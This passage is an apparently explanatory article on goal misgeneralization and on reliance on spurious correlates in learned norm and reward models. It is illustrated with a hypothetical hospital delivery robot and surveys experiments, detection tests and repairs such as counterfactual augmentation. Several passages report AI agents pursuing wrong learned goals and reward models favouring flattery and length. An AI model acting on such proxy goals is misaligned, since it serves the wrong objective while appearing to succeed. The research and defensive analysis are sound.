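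The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels reversed the ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Unlike a corner of a maze, keys are useful for the intended goal, but only until the agent has enough to open every chest.

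Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal. It compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-directed agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path where the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

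An agent's own success can also lead it into situations where the learned goal and the intended goal call for different behavior. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes prevented this.

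In another of their cases, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often alongside a demonstrator that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the demonstrator with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. A robot that learned hospital rules by following a careful porter could fail in the same way if a careless porter took over.

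### One ambiguity, two failures

Both problems begin with data that fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. She has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Weights of −5, +2 and +1 predict the same two choices, but an assistant that learned them would choose expensive night flights whenever it could.

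Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralization because the customer's choices were correct data. But if engineers then trained a second agent to maximise the learned weights, that agent would receive a wrong reward. The name of the failure therefore depends on which component one examines. The same is true of a norm model that learned from correct labels to rely on spurious correlates.

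In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a lemma. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions, and pursuing the second objective on some other distribution gives very poor results on the first. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the second objective on that other distribution.

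The proof is short because an agent that switches objectives outside the training distributions is still optimal inside them, so the method cannot rule it out. The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, but doesn't give its probability. Real training methods favor some equally good solutions over others, such as those that use simple features, and these biases can help or harm. The lemma also requires exact ambiguity between the two goals, which would hold if signs and examinations had always coincided in the training wards and the robot's sensor made no errors. A single doorway where sign and examination differed would end the exact ambiguity, but the robot might still learn the wrong goal.

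Two further theorems in the same paper correspond to the two failures, for an evaluator that rewards answers it believes to be true. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under that feedback reproduces them. If it would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce either an honest agent or one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts. In the hospital, a supervisor who judged every case by the door sign would be wrong at 5% of doorways in a learnable way, and a robot that was optimal under that supervisor's feedback would copy those errors. If the signs had always been right in training, the same supervisor could end up with either an honest robot or one that predicts the supervisor's verdicts.

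The two failures can also occur together. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, but the actor had learned to move right.

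In a hospital, then, repairing a norm model may not repair a robot trained on it. Suppose the norm model follows the signs, which match the examinations at 95% of doorways, and the robot learns a route map that matches the norm model's verdicts at 95%. If the errors are independent, the robot's choices match the examinations at 90.5% of doorways (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Correcting the norm model would not change the route map until the robot trained again. A robot that consulted the norm model before each action would benefit immediately.

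### Predicting what an agent will pursue

The early experiments each showed one or two wrong goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They first trained twelve agents, one for each object. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, to produce 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted three million steps.

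They tested all 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. This made 276 test environments, with 100 episodes each. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Scoring each object, much as chess ratings score players, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

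Shape generally outweighed colour, but not for every object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. This variation may help explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. How easily a network can pick out the particular colour and shape seems to predict the agent's preference better than any general rule about colour and shape.

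Preferences learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the second stage mainly strengthened the preference for the shared feature, red, and added little preference for crosses. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

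### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the agent's 4.8 million network weights, it simulates how training changes ten numbers, w. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and the matrix S describes how strongly the features influence learning and one another. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Each training stage changes w so as to increase

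J = p + τ · h(p)

where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at p = 0.5, and τ sets how far the agent falls short of perfect reliability. Without distractor objects, J is at its maximum when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value towards 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time.

This explains why a shared feature limits how much value a new one gains. If red already contributes to the value of a red cross, that value starts the second stage closer to 1.43, so the cross shape gains less. The table applies the researchers' formula, with their fitted S and τ, to three training histories. For simplicity, all values start at zero and each stage runs to completion.

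| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The cross gains more than twice as much value when it comes first. Similarly, in the experiments, order often mattered when the two goals shared a feature but had no strong effect when they did not.

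To test the method more widely, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with distractor objects, for a total of 298. A single set of 57 fitted settings predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Eight latent numbers worked as well as ten. The next table compares the full method with simpler versions by the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices (lower is better).

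| Version | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage made predictions much worse, while ignoring the order made them only slightly worse, so what an agent trained on seems to matter more than the order of training. A version with a separate score for every agent and object would reach 0.092 at best, so the method also misses some structure. All the agents used the same network design, training algorithm and kind of maze, with one training run per history.

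### Training the norm before or after the task

Brown and Young did not study norms, so any lesson about norms is an inference. Suppose examinations usually take place behind closed doors, and closed doors also slow deliveries. A robot that first learns to deliver quickly will already avoid closed doors. This keeps it out of most examinations, so later training on the norm gives it little reason to learn about examinations themselves. If it learned the norm first, examinations might have more influence, as the cross did in the table.

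Training the norm first also carries a risk, because early correlates persist. A robot that learned to avoid raised signs in its first stage might keep avoiding them after long training on deliveries, even if the signs no longer mattered. The early norm data would therefore need to include many doorways with a raised sign but no examination, or an examination but no raised sign. If the norm and the task have no features in common, the order probably makes little difference.

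The comparison with mazes is loose. Brown and Young's agents learned to reach objects, whereas a norm usually requires an agent to avoid something. Their agents also had only one goal at a time. A hospital, by contrast, could keep penalising interruptions throughout delivery training, which would probably preserve the norm better than training on one and then the other, in either order.

### Why a good average permits a wrong goal

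Rare disagreements between two goals may have little effect on an agent trained for a high average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this and proposes a different training objective. It divides training situations, called levels, by whether they distinguish the true goal from a proxy, an unintended goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than an amount C.

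Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. Rewards are scaled so that a policy's total lies between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In use, its average loss is more than βC.

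In the hospital, a distinguishing level is a doorway where the sign and the examination disagree. For now, we assume that the robot's sensor makes no errors and that the robot earns one point for each correct decision. In the training wards, α is 0.05. A robot that follows the signs averages 0.95 there, so a training method that stops within 0.05 of the best average may produce this robot. In the new wing, β is 0.5 and the robot loses half the available points.

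Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead, with regret G measured against the best policy for each level. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels Λ that gives the current policy π the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The sign-following robot has regret 1 at any doorway where the sign is wrong. The adversary can choose those doorways exclusively, however rare they were in the original data, so this robot's worst-case regret is 1 instead of 0.05. The theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels, including the one in use. The adversary could have chosen that mixture, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst case.

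The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The situations met in use must be among those the adversary can choose.
- The reward must be correct in all of them, including the rare ones.
- The policy must be able to observe everything about the level that matters. If it cannot, the guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

The hospital's real sensor, which is right 80% of the time, does not meet the last condition. A policy that follows this sensor has a regret of 0.2 at every kind of doorway, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Minimising worst-case regret would therefore select this policy, lowering accuracy in the old wards from 95% to 80%.

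Maximising the worst-case reward would be less reliable than minimising the worst-case regret. If the cheese in a maze is walled off, every policy gets zero reward, so an adversary looking for low rewards can keep choosing that maze, and the agent learns nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary looking for high regret has no reason to choose it.

### How well regret-based training worked

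Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-world games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The standard method, domain randomization, trains on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so there seems to be no single safe proportion.

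They compared this with two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to those levels and keeps the variants that produce high regret. Both methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels in training and worked at proportions where domain randomization failed. In the corner game, for example, every regret-based version learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing.

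The main weakness was estimating regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. With exact values from a program that solved each maze, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. Without that program, the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. In keys and chests, the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this method underestimated its regret there, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

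When the training levels didn't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, ACCEL's success depended on whether its changes could create levels that did. The changes used in the main experiments could not. In additional tests, ACCEL prevented the problem when its changes could move the cheese away from the corner. A designer therefore doesn't need to know which proxy the agent will learn, but the simulator must be able to produce the cases that reveal it.

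This approach depends on a correct reward, so it would not correct a norm model that relies on signs. If that norm model supplied the reward, a sign-following robot would have no regret at any doorway, and the adversary would not expose the error.

### Using new levels without rewards

A hospital that can observe its new wing but can't label the data from it can still learn from the new situations that two goals differ. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they call concept extrapolation, on the problem of the same name. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each.

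Their algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. It produced two reward functions that fitted the training data but differed on the new images. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them after seeing an example of each, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained on the chosen function for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

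| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| New method, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| New method, reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

An agent that only moves right gets some coins by accident, so its success rate serves as a baseline. The standard agent got the coin 3.6 percentage points more often than this baseline, possibly because it avoided obstacles better, and the agent with human feedback got it 16.2 points more often. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the agent with human feedback went back for the coin.

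Because this method works on the reward function, it could in principle also help with a norm model. In the new wing, a candidate model based on signs and one based on examinations would give different answers at half of the doorways, and a nurse could show which model was right by judging one of those doorways. This works only if the algorithm produces those two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues reported results for only one game, in which the two goals were easy to tell apart in an image, and their algorithm is a company's proprietary product.

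## How to detect reliance on a correlate

A nurse can use a single doorway to choose between a norm model based on signs and one based on examinations, but only once somebody suspects that the model in use follows the signs. High accuracy on held-out doorways from the training wards gives no reason to suspect this, because the sign is right at 95% of those too. A sensor-based model scores lower on those doorways, at 80%, although it does better than the sign-based model in the new wing.

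Testing in a new place may not help either if the result is a single average. Suppose the signs in another building are right at 90% of doorways. The sign-following model scores 90% there and the sensor-based model scores 80%. But at the doorways where the sign is wrong, the sign-following model is never right, while the sensor-based model is right 80% of the time.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in widely used benchmarks. The new data contained coherent subsets, some making up more than half of it, where higher accuracy on the original data predicted lower accuracy. Across the new data as a whole, models that did better on their original data usually also did better, which many researchers had taken as a sign that harmful correlates are rare. *Why it's critical to move beyond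 overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis) gives a medical example from the same work, in which some of the models that read chest X-rays best at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high.

### Three tests for the delivery robot

The easiest test is to score the model on doorways the hospital has already labelled, looking only at those where the label contradicts the sign. About 50 of 1,000 held-out doorways meet this condition. The norm model gets all 50 wrong, whereas a sensor-based model would get about 40 right. The test needs enough contradictions. A sample of 100 doorways would contain only about five, and no sample would contain any if the signs had always been right. A poor score could also have another cause. If staff forget the sign mainly in emergencies, and emergencies also confuse the sensor, any model would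 do badly on these doorways.

Flipping one input at a time rules out that explanation, because everything else about the doorway stays the same. The engineers run the model on a recorded doorway, reverse the sign reading and run it again, then do the same with the sensor reading. Flipping the sign changes the verdict at all 1,000 doorways, and flipping the sensor changes it at none. The test needs no labels, because it only compares the model's verdicts with each other. For the same reason, it shows which inputs the model uses but not which ones it ought to use, so the engineers have to know already that a sign does not make entry wrong.

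Engineers should also look at the scores behind the verdicts. Flipping the sign moves the model's log-odds by 5.89 and flipping the sensor moves them by 2.77, so the model does use the sensor. An engineer who recorded only the robot's choices, however, could conclude that the two inputs matter equally. If the norm weight λ is 30 and a detour loses 5 points, the robot takes the detour whenever the predicted violation exceeds 0.167, and flipping either input changes its choice at half of the doorways.

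A crossed test set takes the most work to build because someone has to collect or stage cases in which the cause and the suspected correlate vary independently. The table shows the correct verdicts for 250 doorways of each combination.

| Doorway | Norm model | Sensor alone | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination, sign up | 250 | 200 | 125 |
| Examination, sign down | 0 | 200 | 125 |
| No examination, sign up | 0 | 200 | 125 |
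| No examination, sign down | 250 | 200 | 125 |
| Total of 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 500 |

The norm model's total score of 50% doesn't show what is wrong, because a coin toss would score the same. The individual rows show the problem, because only a model that follows the sign is always right in the first and last rows, where the sign and the examination agree, and always wrong in the middle two. A hospital could see this with far fewer than 1,000 doorways. If the sign and the examination disagreed at ten doorways, a sensor-based model would get all ten wrong only about once in ten million tries. This test also works when the correlate was perfect in the training data, unlike the search for contradictions.

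### Crossed cues in robot control

Gerigk and colleagues tested robot policies by pairing each instruction with the irrelevant cue, such as a viewpoint or a cup colour, that had accompanied the other task in training. They measured how often the robot completed the instructed task and also the shortcut rate, which is how often it attempted the task that belonged to the cue. In the simulated task with two bowls, an attempt counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closed.

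The two figures are separate because a robot arm can fail without following the cue. SmolVLA rarely completed the instructed task from a swapped viewpoint, yet its shortcut rate was zero. When a norm model gives only yes-or-no verdicts, however, every wrong verdict at a crossed doorway matches the sign, so the engineers have to compare the rows to tell whether the model is relying on the sign or guessing.

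The researchers also tried to stop the policies from using the cues, with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, an extra classifier learns to predict the task from the image features alone, while the visual part of the policy learns to make that classifier fail. The image features therefore keep changing, and the written instruction becomes the more reliable indicator of the task. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs with widely separated viewpoints.

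| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed cues | Success, cues as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in every policy that had it except π0.5, where one of the three runs still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time. SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had no shortcut, so a cue can apparently disrupt a policy without making it attempt the wrong task. Measuring only the shortcut rate would miss that kind of harm.

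In a second simulator, where the background colour was the cue, scrubbing lowered π0's shortcut rate from 100% to zero and raised its success rate in crossed trials from zero to 62%. On a real robot, one SmolVLA variant had always followed the combination of cup colour and towel. After scrubbing, it completed the instructed task in every crossed trial. The robot test used only two tasks and one training run per condition.

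The repair requires setting the extra classifier's influence on training separately for each policy and task, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best on crossed cases. They don't yet have a reliable way to choose them from ordinary data, so a hospital without crossed cases could not tune the method.

### Proposing and checking cues automatically

All three tests assume that somebody has named the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that step for text classifiers, then check each proposed cue. Their procedure has four stages:

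1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false of any text, such as whether a sentence contains "not" or "never".
2. A program applies every pattern to the training examples and keeps those with a statistical link to a label. The test is Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the large number of patterns tried. The link must also raise the odds of the label at least 1.5 times, and it must reappear in examples that the program had set aside.
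3. Among texts that contain the cue but have a different label, the program checks whether the classifier still predicts the cue's label unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the cue and keep the meaning, and a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The classifier counts as using the cue if its predicted probability for the cue's label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

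The third stage is the search for contradictions, and the fourth is a flip in one direction. Both are necessary because the statistical screen cannot separate correlates from causes. In the hospital's training wards, the odds of an examination are 361 times as high with a raised sign as with a lowered one, and 16 times as high with a positive sensor reading as with a negative one, so the sign and the sensor reading would both pass the screen easily.

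Ravuru and Srivastava tried the procedure on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The largest effects came from shared vocabulary. When an edit reduced the overlap in words between two sentences, BERT's predicted probability that one followed from the other fell by 11 to 15 points. The researchers trained both models on the same data and tested them on the same edits, so the difference in the number of patterns used must come from the models.

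The cue with the strongest statistical link was a word like "always" in one sentence and a word like "never" in the other. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither model passed the final check for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong link in the data. This case is weak evidence for that, because removing the cue lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points, more than removing either of two cues that BERT was judged to use. The test had only 27 pairs of texts, too few to establish an effect of that size.

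Their results on film reviews support the conclusion better. Lists of words such as "superb" or "stupid" raised the odds of a positive or negative label about fivefold on average. But edits that removed the listed words and preserved each review's opinion moved BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 cues tested passed the check. BERT evidently detected the same opinion from the rest of the review.

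The case closest to a norm model was a classifier of toxic online comments. The table shows how much BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell when edits removed some of the ten cues.

| Cue removed | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Words for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Religious words | 43.0 |
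| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

When a comment contained more than one cue, the edits usually removed several at once, so each figure is an upper limit for its cue. In a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, all ten except interjections still had a clear effect on BERT. When the researchers used the other nine cues to balance the data and retrained only the classifier's last layer, accuracy in its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The groups were toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. Earlier work that relied on people to label the identities had reached 70.1%.

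The procedure lists insults as a spurious cue alongside the names of religions, although an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The procedure can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person has to decide whether the pattern causes the violation. If engineers removed every cue the procedure found, the model could miss insults.

### Edits that change more than one feature

Flipping a sensor reading changes a single number, but editing a text or an image may also change things nobody meant to change. If the hospital's robot judged doorways by camera and the engineers painted the sign out of a photograph, the model might react to the smudge they left. In *UNMASK*, a reviewer who checked 100 of the accepted edits found that six had changed the correct label.

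*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for such side effects when measuring how an attribute of an answer, such as its length or tone, affects a reward model's score. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the attribute also picks up the effects of everything that happens to accompany it. If the gloomy answers in a collection contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize gloom.

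A better approach is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, then compare the two scores. In practice, the rewriting model also fixes spelling and tidies the format without being asked. RATE therefore rewrites the answer a second time, back to its original attribute, and compares the two rewritten versions. Let R be the reward model's score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of answer y with and without the attribute. The estimated effect for one answer is

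- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the answer originally had the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it did not

The researchers tested this on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still scored −5.6 when rewritten again to restore the vowel. The first rewrite also corrected the typing errors, which accounts for the whole difference of 2.0, so comparing it with the original would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the full set of reviews, the two simpler estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near it.

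Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and add to the score separately from the attribute. In the photograph example, painting a sign out and painting one in would have to leave similar smudges, and a smudge would have to shift the score equally with and without a sign. No objective standard exists for a good rewrite, so people have to judge a sample of rewrites by reading them.

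For widely used reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for long answers came from other features of those answers. By RATE's estimate, a reward model designed to reduce another's length bias improved on it less than it first seemed to.

Even a clean edit doesn't show whether the model's reaction is a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vague answers. A flip test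 on features of style therefore needs people's judgements of the same pairs. The doorway test doesn't need them, because nobody objects to entering an empty room with a raised sign.

### Evidence from inside a model

Behavioural tests establish that a cue changes a model's output. Looking at the model's internal activity can show where the cue takes effect, and sometimes how strongly, before the model has acted at all. Gerigk and colleagues devised such a measure for robot policies, called the action margin. Let h be the policy's internal representation of its next action in a crossed case. Let c_task be its average representation in training for the instructed task, and c_cue the average for the task that went with the cue. Then

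m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If h lies on the line between the two averages, nine tenths of the way towards the cue's, m is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A negative m means that the planned action is closer to the instructed task. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint, the margin ranked the combinations by shortcut rate almost correctly (Kendall's tau = 0.83), without any need to run the robot. The measure still requires crossed cases as inputs, so investigators must already suspect a particular cue.

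Finding a cue inside a model does not show that the model relies on it. After task scrubbing, a simple classifier could still read the task from the policy's image features, even though most of the policies no longer acted on that information. An internal measure can also miss reliance that is present. When training penalised policies for attending to the image, an internal measure of the instruction's influence rose above 90% in every policy tested, but on crossed cases π0 still attempted the wrong task 68% of the time and π0.5 79% of the time. An internal measure can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once training optimises something close to it, much as a learned reward does when an agent optimises it.

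Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the parts of a model that seem to handle moral judgement respond to morality at all. Researchers in this field typically give a model a prompt ending in "is morally" and look for parts that influence whether it continues with a word like "justified" or "wrong". Such a part might respond to moral content, to judgement by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, some by another standard such as manners or prudence, and some only described better and worse things. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. Each phrase appeared with and without the word "morally".

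The answer differed between parts of the models. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an earlier search had found ten in each model that strongly influenced moral answers. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total influence on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an independent benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. The heads therefore do more than detect a cue word, but they are not specific to morality. They even had a similar share for phrases about good or bad luck, which don't judge anyone's conduct.

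Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a large set of features that people can try to interpret, gave a different result. For one small model, Liga and colleagues took 91 features that separated moral from neutral prompts and swapped the prompts' final words. This is in effect a crossed test of the features, and the table shows their average activation.

| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
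|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The new pairs confirmed, in all 14 autoencoders tested, that changing the last word had a much larger effect than changing the content. With "morally" at the end, phrases about non-moral topics such as a harvest activated the supposedly moral features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, even moral phrases barely activated them in most cases. A norm model built on these features would mostly detect the word "morally", and a test set in which every moral prompt contained that word would not reveal the problem.

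The study also shows how easily a poor comparison can make a component look "moral". In the same small model, the average influence of a head was 2.25 times as large on moral prompts as on the original neutral ones. When the comparison prompts also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words, the ratio was 1.03. The evidence about the heads is also limited because the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the prompts were short. When the models had to choose between two labelled options instead of supplying a word of praise or blame, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than every random removal in only about half of the models.

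Internal evidence can explain a behavioural result or indicate that a proposed monitor measures the wrong thing, but only with the same crossed comparisons. The saliency map that exposed the feeding robot's faulty reward likewise helped because the researchers knew what a correct response would look like. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders can help when the misleading feature is simple, but they often fail on data from a new distribution, where a norm model's reliance on a correlate does harm.

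### Correlates that nobody suspects

A norm model can pass every test its engineers thought of and still rely on a correlate they missed. Even a crossed test set can introduce a new correlate. For example, if staff staged all the examinations in the afternoon, the light in the corridor would predict them. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave the other agents irrelevant habits, but this tested only for reliance on habits of that kind.

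Such a list can grow long for language reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. It also found two new biases: a preference for the style of particular language models, and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

Automated searches find more candidate correlates, but they still miss some. Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. On the toxicity data, it recovered six of the eight identities that people had labelled, missing "male" and "female". Ranking single words by their link to the label did much worse, returning insults and no identities. In one part of a reward benchmark, none of 95 candidate patterns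 passed the statistical screen. Such a result could mean that the data contain no misleading cues or that the code could not express them.

The search for a correlate can also start from the model's mistakes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes 50 pairs of answers and has a language model propose reasons for the reward model's preferences. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reward model's preference in that pair differed from people's, and if editing the answers in both directions changed the scores as the reason predicts. At the hospital, a random sample of 50 doorways from the training wards would give this method only two or three of the norm model's mistakes to work from.

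The method of Salaudeen and colleagues requires no hypothesis about the cue. They trained thousands of models on the original data and looked for new examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong, excluding examples that were just hard to classify. In the new wing, this would identify the doorways where the sign is wrong, provided the models relied on the sign to different degrees. Someone would then have to notice the signs at those doorways. The method also needs correct labels from the new wing, so a nurse would have to record where examinations were under way before the robot could safely start work there.

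## Repairing the model with counterfactual examples, masking and invariance

Engineers who discover that the norm model relies on the door signs can change its training data so that the signs no longer predict examinations. They usually do this through counterfactual augmentation, which means adding counterfactual pairs to the training data. Each pair consists of two examples that differ in one chosen feature, each with its correct label.

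In the simplest version, the engineers copy every recorded doorway, flip the sign in the copy and keep everything else, including the label. The 1,000 doorways from the training wards become 2,000.

| Doorway | Recorded | Copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination, sign up | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Examination, sign down | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| No examination, sign up | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| No examination, sign down | 475 | 25 | 500 |

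A raised sign now occurs equally often with and without an examination, so the sign's weight falls from 2.94 to ln(500/500) = 0. The sensor keeps its weight of 1.39, and the model's verdicts now depend only on the sensor. Accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in the training wards and rises from 50% to 80% in the new wing, so the repair raises overall accuracy if more than a third of the robot's doorways are in the new wing.

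### How many copies the robot needs

Copies can be expensive if somebody has to restage each scene. Suppose the engineers copy only a share q of the cases, chosen at random. For every 500 recorded examinations, the data then contain 475 + 25q with the sign up and 25 + 475q with the sign down. Dividing both numbers by 25 gives the sign's new weight:

ln((19 + q) / (1 + 19q))

When the two cues disagree, the model follows the sensor once this weight is below the sensor's own weight, ln 4. That requires 19 + q < 4 + 76q, or q > 0.2.

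| Share of cases copied | Weight of the sign | Accuracy in the new wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.88 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.39 | Sign and sensor tie |
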